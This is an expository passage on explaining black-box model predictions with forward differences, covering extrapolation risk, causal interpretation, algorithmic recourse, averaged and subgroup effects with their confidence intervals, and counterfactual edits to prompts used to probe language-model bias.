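- The score depends on the width of the box. At a point with P = 0.075, the risk is 0.57. If one extreme case doubles the feature's range, U halves and the risk at the same point drops to 0.40, although nothing has changed nearby.
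- The number of cases doesn't enter the formula. A sparse corner gets the same score in a data set of a thousand cases as in one of ten million, although the larger one may have plenty of cases there.

Munson and Kegelmeyer (2012), in *Estimating Extrapolation Risk in Supervised Machine Learning*, compared groups of CERT trees with a score based on closeness in the forest. In one test, they trained a forest to distinguish regional news from paid death notices in the *New York Times*, then gave it articles about real estate. The forest did not use a feature that was important for recognising the new topic, so its measure of closeness left that feature out too. In another test, a classifier trained on 18,588 Windows files from 2010 had to find malware among files from 2011. Here the forest's measure was needed alongside CERT, because CERT can stop splitting too early and label an empty area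 low-risk along with the data next to it. They concluded that the two approaches complement each other.

They also describe an existing classifier at Sandia National Laboratories that had trouble with rare anomalies. They checked 75 of the predictions where the classifier was confident but the CERT risk was high, and 70 were outliers that a human analyst needed to see. A confident prediction at the changed point is therefore poor evidence that the model is reliable there.

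For a single explanation, the analyst should compute the risk for both the observed and the changed case. If the observed case is unusual, even a tiny step relies on predictions based on little data. Looking up the recorded cases closest to the changed one also helps. If the forest's data contain a dozen days at about 13 °C in the same season and with similar weather, the bike company can compare the rentals on those days with the prediction.

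### Leaving cases out

When Löwe and colleagues raised the temperature by 5 °C, they left out the 48 hottest of the 731 days. The average effect of 307 rentals therefore doesn't show whether more heat would put cyclists off on a day that is already hot.

If five more degrees lowered rentals by 500 on each of those 48 days, including them would reduce the average to 254. But the forest can't be used to estimate the differences for those days, because its predictions stay level beyond the hottest recorded temperature. If the analyst keeps the hottest days, their differences will mostly reflect this leveling.

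Exclusion also affects comparisons between steps, since a five-degree increase excludes the hottest days and a five-degree decrease excludes the coldest. An individual day that fails the check gets no explanation, but the analyst can try a shorter step for it, as long as the report states the step used.

Sometimes the analyst should keep such cases on purpose. Löwe and colleagues acknowledge that forward differences outside the data are still valid descriptions of the model, though they are likely to be poor descriptions of the process that generated the data. An auditor may want that description of the model. A bank's scoring system will score any application, however odd the combination of income, age and debt, and the applicant will get a loan or a refusal as a result. The bike company may one day face a heatwave 5 °C above its record, and its forest will then predict roughly the same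 rentals as for the hottest day so far. An audit can reveal this in advance if the analyst uses the risk score to label unusual cases instead of removing them.

### Real patterns that mislead

A changed case can be realistic and still give the wrong idea about cause and effect. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, recall a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Their death rate really was lower, because a policy sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Adding asthma to a patient's record would therefore lower the model's predicted risk, but a hospital that sent asthmatics home because of the low predicted risk would put them in danger.

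In the bike model, a 10-point drop in humidity raises predicted rentals by 108 on average. Löwe and colleagues warn against reading this as a causal effect, because temperature influences both humidity and people's willingness to cycle. Temperature is therefore a confounder, a variable that influences both the feature and the outcome. Suppose each extra degree adds 100 rentals and lowers humidity by 0.8 points, while humidity has no effect on rentals. A model trained only on humidity would predict up to 125 more rentals for each point that humidity falls. Lowering humidity by 10 points could then raise its prediction by 1,250, although drying the air would not increase actual rentals.

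The forest uses temperature as a feature, and the humidity step holds temperature fixed. If the forest had learned the separate effects perfectly, temperature would no longer confound the result. But forests usually consider only a random subset of features at each split, so humidity can stand in for temperature where temperature isn't available. Some of the 108 rentals may therefore be due to temperature. Confounders missing from the data are a bigger problem. For example, a downpour during the morning rush hour raises humidity and discourages cyclists, but one weather entry per day may not record it.

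The company can still use the forest to decide how many bikes to put out. It enters tomorrow's forecast, with all the features at their expected values, and needs only an accurate prediction. It doesn't need to know the causal effect of the weather because it can't change the weather.

### When holding the other features fixed gives a causal effect

Zhao and Hastie noticed that a common way of plotting black-box models has the same formula as a standard tool of causal inference. The partial dependence plot averages the individual curves of all cases. The back-door adjustment, which Pearl introduced in 1993, estimates what would happen to an outcome Y if someone set the features in S to a value v:

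E[Y | set X_S to v] = average over all cases of E[Y | X_S = v, X_-S]

If the model predicts the expected outcome accurately, the right-hand side is the partial dependence plot at v. The equation holds when the moved features do not affect any of the unmoved features X_-S, and the unmoved features together block every "back-door path", meaning every route by which a common cause could make the moved features and the outcome vary together.

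Under the same conditions, the forward difference for one case estimates the average change in the outcome among cases with the same values for the unchanged features. This average can differ from the effect for that individual, because two patients with identical records can respond differently to the same treatment.

Zhao and Hastie list three requirements for a causal reading: a model that predicts well, knowledge of the causal structure, and a suitable plot. A forward difference can take the place of the plot, but good predictions alone aren't enough. In data on 398 car models, they examined how fuel economy depends on acceleration with the other features fixed. A random forest, a boosted tree model and a Bayesian tree model gave small effects that differed in sign. An analyst who had tried only one of these standard tools would have missed the discrepancy. Zhao and Hastie stress that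 such plots should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

Zhao and Hastie's analysis of house prices in 506 areas of Boston shows what happens when a feature held fixed is a consequence of the one being changed. Prices tend to be higher further from the city's employment centres. But with all the other features fixed, the forest predicts lower prices further out, with most of the drop at the shortest distances. They suggest that distance raises prices indirectly, for instance because there is less crime in the suburbs. Holding the crime rate fixed removes this indirect effect and leaves only buyers' preference for living closer to work.

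### Held fixed or free to respond

Suppose a model uses two features,

f = 2·X₁ + 3·X₂

and in the world X₁ affects X₂ through

X₂ = 0.5·X₁ + U

where U stands for everything else that affects X₂. A case with X₁ = 4 and X₂ = 3 has a prediction of 17. Raising X₁ to 5 while holding X₂ at 3 gives 19, so the ordinary forward difference is 2.

If X₂ responds, the analyst first works out U for this case, which is 3 − 0.5·4 = 1. Keeping U at 1 and setting X₁ to 5 gives X₂ = 2.5 + 1 = 3.5. The new prediction is 10 + 10.5 = 20.5, so the change is 3.5. The extra 1.5 comes from the half-unit rise in X₂, which the model multiplies by 3. Both results are forward differences from the same observed point, the first with step (1, 0) and the second with step (1, 0.5). The 0.5 comes from the causal equation.

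A correlation between the two features doesn't reveal which step is right:

| Why X₁ and X₂ vary together | Response of X₂ when X₁ rises by 1 | Change in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ affects X₂ | +0.5 | 3.5 |
| X₂ affects X₁ | 0 | 2 |
| Something else affects both | 0 | 2 |

All three explanations can fit the same records equally well. An analyst who changes X₂ along with X₁ to match the pattern in the data will get about 3.5 in each case, but this is the effect of changing X₁ only if X₁ affects X₂.

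Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, turn this calculation into a plotting method. The user supplies a causal model of the features. For each case and each value of the chosen feature, the method computes how the other features would respond, enters the changed case into the black box, and plots the prediction. They call the result total dependence. If the method instead keeps the other features at their recorded values, the plot shows direct dependence.

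They prove that direct dependence is identical to the ordinary individual curve, whatever the causal model. A forward difference is the gap between two points on that curve, so it always has at least one valid causal reading, as the direct effect of the changed entry on the prediction with the other entries held fixed. They emphasise that the theorem applies to the prediction and not necessarily to the real outcome. In lecture slides, Loftus separates the two questions as "What does this model do with" a feature and "How does this model depend on" it.

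The two kinds of dependence can have opposite signs. In a simulation by Loftus and colleagues, parental income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salary S:

F = 2P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise

If P rises from 1 to 1.2 and funding stays fixed, the salary given by the formula falls by 0.44. If funding responds to the change in P, funding rises by 1.46 and the salary rises by 1.02. The random forest trained on these data got the direct effect wrong. Its predicted salaries rose with income even when funding was fixed.

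The empty corners of the box probably explain this error. At P = 1.2, funding is typically about 3.46, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Holding it at 2, the typical value for P = 1, puts the case more than seven standard deviations below that, where the forest had hardly any data. Letting funding respond to the change in P moves the case to where the data are, so a step based on the right causal model also tends to be more realistic.

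The sign also reversed in real data. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network on protein measurements from human cells to predict the level of one protein, p44/42, and took their causal model from a published diagram of the cell's signalling. Raising the level of another protein, PKA, lowered the prediction overall when the other proteins were held fixed, but raised it when the proteins it affects could change in response.

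Some features can't stay fixed, even in theory, when another changes. Loftus and colleagues give the example of GDP, population and GDP per capita, where changing one must change at least one other. For a patient who is 1.75 m tall, going from 70 to 75 kg raises the body mass index from 22.9 to 24.5. If the model uses both weight and body mass index, the step has to change both, and we can calculate the change in body mass index without a causal theory.

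The choice also affects audits for discrimination. Suppose the model above ignored X₁ and used only 3·X₂. Changing X₁ with X₂ fixed would leave the prediction unchanged, but if X₁ affects X₂, raising X₁ by 1 would still raise the prediction by 1.5. An auditor who tests only the direct effect of a protected characteristic would miss discrimination that works through income or place of residence. Loftus and colleagues note that their method can show the effect of a characteristic the predictive model doesn't use, provided the causal model includes it.

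A wrong causal model gives a misleading plot. When several causal models are plausible, Loftus and colleagues suggest plotting the range of results across them, which at least shows how much the conclusion depends on the model assumed. Causal interpretation is harder when the explanation uses units that aren't the model's own inputs, such as an object in an image instead of its pixels. Something unmeasured may then influence both the object's presence and the prediction. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* addresses this case. With a table of features, the analyst enters every input directly, so no hidden variable can come between the inputs and the prediction.

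### Turning a difference into advice

People refused a loan usually want to know what they could do about it. Algorithmic recourse is the study of actions that would reverse such a decision. Many methods start from a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to the recorded features that flips the decision, and present that change as advice.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that this can be bad advice. In their example, a bank approves a loan if

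salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 scores $200,000. With savings held fixed, the salary would have to rise by the full $25,000, to $100,000. But suppose people save 30 percent of their salary. A raise of h then adds 0.3h to savings, and the score rises by

h + 5 × 0.3h = 2.5h

A raise of $10,000, to a salary of $85,000, is enough, and it also increases the savings to $28,000. Advice based on the held-fixed difference would work, but the recommended raise would be two and a half times as large as necessary.

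In other cases the advice fails altogether. Karimi and colleagues imagine a farming team whose model predicts a better rice harvest at a higher altitude, with everything else the same. If every 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by 1 °C, moving the paddy uphill also cools it, and the predicted harvest may not improve. They prove that changing only the features named in a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to produce the case it describes only if those features affect no others. The alternative is to keep the affected features from changing, which may be expensive or impossible. The loan applicant would have to spend all the extra savings, and the farmers would have to heat a field.

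For a loan, the model's output is the decision, so the advice depends only on how the features affect each other. Medical advice also depends on how the features affect the real outcome. A patient who lowers their blood pressure wants to avoid a heart attack, so a lower predicted risk helps them only if their real risk falls too.

Karimi and others later proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, according to the survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They proposed a method that needs only a diagram of which features affect which, and looks for actions that succeed with high probability. Even the diagram is often uncertain. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) give the example of a mortgage applicant whose data can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving.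 The easiest action under each possibility fails if the other is true. Changing both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works either way, because neither feature is left to change in response to the other.

Li and colleagues tested two search methods on simulated data in which they knew the true causal model. One accepts an action only if it works under every diagram that fits the data. The other accepts an action that works under a chosen share of them. For 1,000 simulated people with 20 features each, and a required share of 80 percent, the results were:

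| Requirement | People who received a recommendation | Recommendations that really worked |
|---|---|---|
| Works under every diagram | 341 | 251 (74%) |
| Works under 80 percent of diagrams | 436 | 184 (42%) |

The looser rule gave advice to 95 more people than the strict rule but helped 67 fewer. All 436 of its recommendations passed a fresh check against the fitted models, so that check did not reveal the failures. The rule allowed an action to fail under four of the 20 possible diagrams, including the true one. With only three features the gap was small, with about 99 percent of recommendations working under the strict rule and 95 percent under the looser one.

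The strict rule can leave people with no advice. In a loan example, when applicants couldn't change their savings directly, the rule found an action for 20 percent of them when there were four possible diagrams and 2 percent when there were eight. Both rules assume that the true diagram is among the candidates and that no hidden factor affects several features at once. Li and colleagues recommend listing the diagrams under which each suggested action would fail.

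A bank can avoid part of this problem by stating a condition instead of recommending an action. For example, it can tell the applicant, "If your salary is $85,000 and your savings are $28,000 when you reapply, this model will approve the loan." That statement is true however the features affect one another, provided the bank keeps the same model, but the applicant still has to work out how to reach those amounts.

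## Averaging over many cases

A forward difference explains one prediction, but people who use a model often want to know what a change does in general, such as how five more degrees affect predicted rentals over all the days in the file. The usual answer is an average. If the data set has n cases and x⁽ⁱ⁾ is case number i, the average effect of a step h_S is

AME = (1/n) · Σᵢ [f(x_S⁽ⁱ⁾ + h_S, x_-S⁽ⁱ⁾) − f(x⁽ⁱ⁾)]

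The analyst applies the same step to each case, computes each forward difference, and takes the mean, which is usually called the average marginal effect (AME).

The effect at the average case reverses the order. The analyst first averages every feature, which gives an artificial case m, and then computes a single forward difference for it:

f(m_S + h_S, m_-S) − f(m)

A subgroup average, or conditional average marginal effect (cAME), is the mean effect over only the cases that meet some condition, such as days no warmer than 16 °C.

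Each summary loses part of the local explanation. The average effect uses real cases but doesn't show each case's effect. A reader who learns that five more degrees add 307 rentals on average can't tell that one 8 °C day gains 2,699. The effect at the average case is an exact forward difference, but for a case that may not exist. A subgroup average gives readers the mean effect for their case's group, but not how far their case's effect is from that mean.

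### When the average case is a poor stand-in

Gelman and Pardoe (2007), in *Average Predictive Comparisons for Models with Nonlinearity, Interactions, and Variance Components*, constructed two examples in which the average case is misleading. Both use a logistic regression with a yes-or-no feature u and a numerical feature v. Switching u from 0 to 1 adds the same amount to the log odds of every case, so it changes probabilities near 0.5 much more than those near 0 or 1.

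| Where the cases lie | Effect at the average case | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| At both flat ends of the curve | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Many on the steep part, with their mean near a flat end | 0.03 | 0.11 |

When the cases lie at both ends, switching u moves a typical probability from 0.02 to 0.05, or from 0.96 to 0.99. The mean of v falls in the middle, where the same switch moves the probability from 0.36 to 0.60. This difference of 0.24 is correct for a case in the middle, but hardly any cases are there. In the other example, using the average case understates the effect by almost three quarters.

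Averaging causes another problem for yes-or-no features. In the bike data, 500 of the 731 days are working days, so the working-day feature averages 0.68. A logistic regression can use that value, but a forest that treats the feature as categorical cannot. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that averaging feature values makes sense only for continuous features.

For some models, the average effect over all cases equals the effect at the average case. If f = a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c·x₁·x₂, a step h in x₁ changes the prediction by h·(a + c·x₂). The mean change over all cases and the change at the average case are both h·(a + c·m₂), where m₂ is the mean of x₂. For other models, Feltham notes that researchers increasingly prefer the average effect, although it takes one calculation per case instead of one in total.

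### Steps taken from pairs of cases

The average effect uses one step for everybody, even though a step that is ordinary for one case may be implausible for another. Gelman and Pardoe instead take the steps from the data. For each pair of cases i and j, they give case i the feature value recorded for case j, leave its other features alone, and compute the change in the prediction. They then weight this change by how similar the two cases are in their other features:

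w_ij = 1 / (1 + d_ij²)

Here d_ij is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the gap between two cases in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between features. If a January day of 8 °C and another of 13 °C match in everything else, d is 0 and the step from 8 to 13 °C gets a weight of 1. If the other day is in July and d is 3, the weight is 0.1. Days with similar conditions get more weight because the first day could plausibly have had their temperatures.

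The estimate is a ratio. The numerator adds up the weighted changes in the prediction, counting every step as an increase, and the denominator adds up the weighted step lengths:

Σ w_ij · [f(u_j, v_i) − f(u_i, v_i)] · sign(u_j − u_i) / Σ w_ij · |u_j − u_i|

In this formula, u is the feature being changed and v is all the others. The result is a change per unit, such as rentals per degree, averaged over steps of many lengths. It therefore no longer shows how much the prediction changes for a particular step, such as five degrees.

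The weights reduce the influence of implausible steps without removing them. With eight numerical features in v, two randomly chosen cases have an average squared distance of 16, which gives a weight of about 0.06. Seven hundred such cases have a total weight of about 40, so they can outweigh a handful of close matches. Gelman and Pardoe offer this formula as a default and say that the right weighting depends on the data. The method also requires a lot of computation, because 731 cases form more than half a million ordered pairs and each pair needs its own prediction. Gelman and Pardoe used random subsets of the data to keep the calculation manageable.

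They applied the method to the sentences of 8,446 convicted felons in 39 US counties. A conviction for murder, rape or robbery raised the predicted probability of prison by 0.36 on average, compared with a reference group of lesser offences. They also compared three models whose coefficients have different meanings. The average effects of individual characteristics were similar in all three, but the effect of a county's unemployment rate changed sign in the model that did not include differences between counties.

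### Effects that cancel

The ten-feature simulation of Scholbeck and colleagues uses a function that Friedman published in 1991:

y = 10·sin(πx₁x₂) + 20·(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅

The features range from 0 to 1, and the last five have no effect on y. With steps of 0.1, the fitted model's average effects were 0.92 for x₄ and 0.46 for x₅, close to the true values of 1 and 0.5. The average effect for x₆ was approximately zero.

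However, an average near zero doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant. According to the formula, raising x₃ by 0.1 changes y by

20·[(x₃ − 0.4)² − (x₃ − 0.5)²] = 4x₃ − 1.8

The forward difference for x₃ runs from −1.8 at x₃ = 0 to +1.8 at x₃ = 0.9, the highest starting value that keeps the step in range. Its average over that range is zero, the same as for x₆, even though a step in x₃ can change the output more than a step in x₄ does.

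When effects cancel, Gelman and Pardoe suggest averaging the absolute changes, or squaring the changes, averaging them and taking the square root. The root mean square is 1.04 for x₃, 1 for x₄ and zero for x₆. These summaries show whether a feature matters, but not the direction of its effect.

The spread of the forward differences is another simple check. In Löwe and colleagues' forest for predicting bike rentals, one more degree raises the prediction by 58 rentals on average, but the standard deviation is 165. On a quarter of the days, the prediction falls by 20 or more. With that much spread, it makes sense to look for groups of days with more similar effects.

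### Finding subgroups with a tree

A regression tree can search for groups of cases with similar forward differences. The analyst computes the forward difference for every case and trains a new tree to predict those differences from the features. The training algorithm tries splits such as "temperature up to 16 °C" and chooses one that makes the differences within each group more alike. It can then split each group again. The mean difference in each final group is its subgroup average.

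Scholbeck and colleagues say that effects should be similar within each subgroup and different between subgroups, that every case should belong to exactly one subgroup, and that subgroups should be large and remain stable when the data change slightly. These aims can conflict, because smaller subgroups are usually more uniform but less stable. They use conditional inference trees (CTREE), which choose splits with a statistical test, partly to make the search more stable. They also warn that subgroups with similar effects within each one may not exist.

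Their model of wine ratings, a support vector machine trained on 4,898 wines, shows what a search can find. When they raised each wine's pH by 0.3, the average effect was about zero. They asked the tree for a single split, and it divided the wines by alcohol content:

| Wines | Average change in predicted rating |
|---|---|
| All | about 0 |
| Up to 11.4 percent alcohol | +0.12 |
| Above 11.4 percent alcohol | −0.39 |

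For the two groups to cancel, about three quarters of the wines must be in the low-alcohol group. The researchers repeated the search 500 times, each on a random 63.2 percent of the data, and always got the same split. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), the paper that introduced individual curves, had found a similar interaction between pH and alcohol with a small neural network. There the reader had to spot the interaction in a plot, whereas the tree finds it automatically and gives a threshold.

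Löwe and colleagues searched for two groups in their bike forest after raising the temperature by 5 °C:

| Days | Average change in predicted rentals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All | +307 | 611 |
| Up to about 16 °C | +728 | 437 |
| Above about 16 °C | −196 | 355 |

The overall average suggests that warmer weather brings more rentals, but on the warmer days the forest predicts fewer rentals after the same temperature increase. These figures imply that about 372 of the 683 days are in the cooler group, and that the split accounts for about 57 percent of the variance in the forward differences. The remaining variance is still large. For example, the 8 °C day with a difference of 2,699 is in the cooler group, about four and a half standard deviations above its mean.

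The bike tree split on temperature, the feature that moved, so its groups describe a curve that first rises and then falls. The wine tree split on alcohol while pH moved, which suggests that the two features interact. In Scholbeck and colleagues' two simulations where only x₁ moved, the tree likewise split on x₂ when the formula multiplied the two features but not when it added them. With real data, a split on an unmoved feature is weaker evidence of an interaction, because that feature may be a proxy for the moved one. A split on season, for example, could pick out almost the same days as a split on temperature.

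### Reading an average off the partial dependence curve

Many analysts already have a plot that seems to show average effects, the partial dependence curve:

PD(v) = (1/n) · Σᵢ f(v, x_-S⁽ⁱ⁾)

It gives the average prediction if every case had the value v for the moved feature. The gap between two points on the curve, PD(v + h) − PD(v), looks like an average effect. Scholbeck and colleagues show that the two are equal if the model is linear in the moved features. For one moved feature, such a model has the form

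f(x) = a(x_-S) + b(x_-S)·x_S

where a and b may depend on the unmoved features in any way. Each case's forward difference is then b(x_-S)·h, wherever the case starts. The average effect and the gap on the curve are both the mean of b(x_-S)·h, so they agree. If several features move together, the model also can't contain products of those features.

The equality fails for f = x₁²·x₂. Take two cases, (0, 1) and (2, 3), and raise x₁ by 1. The forward differences are 1 and 15, so the average effect is 8. The mean of x₂ is 2, so the partial dependence curve is 2v², and its gaps depend on the starting value:

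| Start v | PD(v + 1) − PD(v) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 (the mean of x₁) | 6 |
| 2 | 10 |

None of these gaps is 8, and the average of the gaps from the two recorded starting values, 0 and 2, is 6. The curve combines every value of x₁ with every value of x₂, including the unrecorded pairs (0, 3) and (2, 1). The average effect starts only from recorded cases, so it reflects that the case with the higher x₁ also has the higher x₂.

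### Cases already in the target category

When a feature is categorical, the average effect depends on whether the analyst includes cases that already belong to the chosen category. Their forward differences are zero, so including them brings the average closer to zero. The fmeffects package leaves them out because Löwe and colleagues want to describe the effect of changing a value.

Counting days that already have the new value as zeros barely changes the average for rain but greatly reduces it for holidays. The average drop over the 710 dry days is 803 rentals, which becomes 780 if the analyst includes the 21 rainy days as zeros. Switching the 21 holidays in the file to ordinary days adds 196 rentals on average, but including the other 710 days as zeros reduces that average to about 6.

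Both averages are useful, since the 196 is the average increase for the days that change, while the 6 is how much the average prediction over the whole file would rise if there were no holidays. An analyst should report the number of days with each average, especially because each category's average covers a different set of days. For example, switching to clear weather adds an average of 386 rentals over 268 days, so it would be misleading to treat the difference between this figure and the one for rain as the effect of clear weather compared with rain. Averages for numerical steps can have a similar problem, because analysts often exclude cases that the step moves outside the data.

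### Confidence intervals for an average

Scholbeck and colleagues propose a standard confidence interval for a subgroup average:

cAME ± t · SD/√n

SD is the standard deviation of the forward differences in the subgroup, n is the number of cases in it, and t is about 2 for a 95 percent interval in a large group. They suggest setting a minimum group size, because the formula assumes n is large. For the cooler days in the bike model, SD/√n is about 23, so the interval is roughly 728 ± 45.

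This interval estimates how much the average would vary if the analyst drew new days at random and ran them through the same forest. It doesn't account for the possibility that a different forest would give different effects, and the difference can be large. For the switch to rain, the effects have a standard deviation of 384 over 710 days, so the 95 percent interval runs from about −831 to −775. The package guide's forest gives an average of −736, well outside that interval.

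Gelman and Pardoe keep the cases fixed, draw many plausible sets of model parameters, and compute the average effect for each set. They use the standard deviation of those averages as the standard error. This works for a regression, where statisticians know how to draw plausible parameters, but a forest has no small set of parameters to draw.

For such models the analyst can train the model again on different samples of the data. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, describe the calculation for partial dependence and two measures of importance, and it can be adapted to average effects. The analyst trains the model k times, with k around 15, and computes the average effect each time on cases held out of training. If s² is the variance of the k results, the variance of their mean is

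(1/k + c) · s²

The term c corrects for the overlap between the training samples. Its recommended value is the number of test cases divided by the number of training cases. Suppose 15 refits, each trained on two thirds of the data, give average effects with a standard deviation of 40 rentals. The 95 percent interval is about ±22 without the correction and ±65 with c = 0.5. Golchian and Wright found that intervals without the correction generally contained the true value too rarely. The correction relies on assumptions that often fail, but it improves the estimate.

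*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) compares intervals with and without model error for a model that predicts students' mathematics grades from their Portuguese grades, and finds that most of the uncertainty comes from the model. Even the interval that includes model error assumes that the learning method has no systematic bias, an assumption nobody can test.

Adding more cases doesn't solve this, because all the forward differences come from the same model and share its errors. Schulman, Bynum and Wald (2026), in *Unit-level aggregation breaks coverage in causal foundation models*, measured this problem in neural networks that estimate treatment effects. If the errors for any two cases have a correlation ρ, the mean squared error of an average over k cases is

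(σ²/k) · [1 + (k − 1)·ρ]

where σ² is the mean squared error for one case. On a benchmark with 4,802 cases, ρ was only 0.02, but that makes the bracket equal to 97, so the typical error of the average is almost ten times what it would be with independent errors. One model's 95 percent intervals for the full average contained the true value in only 8 of 40 data sets.

### The search adds its own uncertainty

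The interval for a subgroup average also assumes that the analyst chose the group beforehand. A tree chooses groups because their effects look different in the data at hand, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated this for ordinary regression trees that predict an outcome. They computed standard 90 percent intervals for the mean outcome in a region that the tree had found:

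| Strength of the real pattern | Intervals that contained the true mean |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Medium | 89% |
| Strong | 91% |

The problem is therefore worst when there are no real subgroups. The wine split appeared in all 500 searches, so it looks like a strong pattern, and the search probably adds little uncertainty there. But those searches all appear to have used the same trained support vector machine, so they don't show that another model would have the same subgroups.

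The statistical test in CTREE doesn't correct the intervals. *Tree-Values* (2021) points out that CTREE attaches a significance level to each split but doesn't directly provide an interval for a group's mean. In another simulation, *The Resolution of Causal Heterogeneity* (2026) compared intervals for treatment effects in true subgroups and in subgroups learned from the data. Coverage was close to the stated level for the true subgroups but far below it when the learned subgroups were treated as fixed.

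Scholbeck and colleagues leave subgroup uncertainty to future work, but splitting the sample is a simple remedy. The analyst searches for subgroups in one half of the cases and computes the averages and intervals in the other half. The groups then can't reflect chance patterns in the cases used for the averages. However, each half has fewer cases, so the search may miss weaker patterns. To include the model's uncertainty, the analyst can also keep the groups fixed, retrain the model several times, and recompute each group's average.

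## Changing one fact in a text given to a language model

In a table, each fact about a case has its own column, so an analyst can change one entry and leave the rest alone. A text mixes the facts into sentences. Someone might, for instance, give a language model a prompt that describes a job applicant and asks whether to interview them. The prompt as written is then the observed point, and an edit to one stated fact is the step:

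difference = P(answer given the edited prompt) − P(answer given the original prompt)

P is the probability that the model gives a particular answer, such as "yes".

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to choose between two applicants for a nursing job. The first was a 54-year-old man and the second a 26-year-old woman, each with a short description of their strengths. Over 100 trials, the model chose the second applicant 74 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and left everything else the same, the model chose the second applicant in 30 percent of trials, a forward difference of −44 percentage points. The swap changed two facts, one for each applicant, and the difference doesn't show how much each contributed.

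### Reviews with one remark changed

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) is an early benchmark built from such edits. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews to change the opinion on one aspect, which could be the food, service, ambiance or noise. Five people rated each of the resulting 15,089 texts, originals included. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to predict the number of stars, and subtracted its prediction for one version of a review from its prediction for another.

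| Remark changed from negative to positive | Average change in BERT's rating | Average change in people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.90 | +1.84 |
| Service | +1.42 | +0.98 |
| Ambiance | +1.27 | +0.93 |
| Noise | +0.75 | +0.72 |

BERT's ratings respond to food and noise about as much as people's do, but too strongly to service and ambiance. The size of the effect also depends on the end point of the edit. Removing a complaint about the food raised BERT's rating by 1.00, less than turning it into praise did.

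The benchmark was built mainly to test other explanation methods, which had to estimate these differences without seeing the edited review. A simple baseline beat almost all of them by looking up a different review with the desired mix of opinions and using the model's prediction for that review.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that a human editor can only guess how a review would have read if the meal had been different. They instead generated CVs, descriptions of symptoms and interviews with nurses from lists of facts. To change a fact, they updated the facts that depend on it and generated the text again from the same template. In the CVs, changing the applicant's age moved GPT-4o's assessment by 0.36 on their scale, compared with 0.91 for the rule that generated the correct labels. They suspect OpenAI trained the model to react less to demographic details.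 But GPT-4o had never seen the labelling rule, so there was no reason to expect the two numbers to match.

### The size of an edit

An edit from "man" to "woman" works like a change of category, so it has no step size and no non-linearity measure. Changing an age from 54 to 26 is numerically a step of −28, but the model processes the digits as text, and a round number could affect the prediction just because it is round.

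One possible measure of an edit's size is the share of tokens it changes, where tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes. This share does not measure the change in meaning, since adding "not" adds only one word but can reverse a sentence's meaning.

The same change of fact can also be worded in several ways. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on job, loan and university applications. They changed an applicant's gender by swapping pronouns, changing the first name, or adding a word such as "male" to a job title. In the hiring task, four versions of the gender edit gave differences between 2.8 and 5.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, all in favour of women. Each difference was measured for one specific wording, so an analyst should report the exact edit along with the difference.

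### What else changes with the fact

A phrase can state two facts at once. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives the example of "a gay man", where a careless edit to the sexual orientation could also remove the gender.

Researchers often have a language model write the edits, because editing thousands of texts by hand is expensive. These rewrites can also change the grammar or tone. *RATE* (2024), a method for studying models that score replies, corrects for this by rewriting each reply twice. If the first rewrite turns a gloomy reply into a cheerful one, the second turns the cheerful version back into a gloomy one, and the analyst compares the two rewritten texts. Side effects that occur in every rewrite then mostly cancel. However, the comparison starts from a rewritten text instead of the original, so it isn't strictly a forward difference from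 the observed case.

Arcuschin and colleagues used a second model to check whether the edits changed more than they should, and dropped 42 percent of the candidate facts as a result. Some odd cases still passed this check, such as a loan applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation.

Facts that the prompt leaves out are harder to control, because the model's answer can depend on what the stated facts suggest about them. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini whether a shopper would buy each of 40 grocery products. They tried 11 prices, from zero to twice the normal price, and drew 50 answers at each price. The share of simulated shoppers who bought the product first rose with the price and then fell. In a survey of about 1,000 people, the share fell as the price rose.

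When Gui and Toubia asked the model to fill in what the shopper had paid last time and what a competing product cost, both answers rose with the current price. Editing one price therefore changed the other prices the model inferred. Stating those other prices in the prompt fixes them, but also draws more attention to them than a real shopper would give. Stating in the prompt that the price was part of an experiment worked better. Neither remedy helps much in explaining an answer someone has already received, because both change the original prompt.

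### Deleting a fact

The simplest edit is to delete the words that state a fact. In *Double Trouble* (2021), deleting one word lowered the accuracy of three text classifiers by 1 to 5 percentage points, and deleting about half the words lowered it by 16 to 26. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) explains that deletion distorts explanations because texts with missing pieces are unlike the training data, so the model's output for them depends partly on chance factors such as the random numbers that training started from. The same problem occurs in a table when changing a value produces a row unlike the data.

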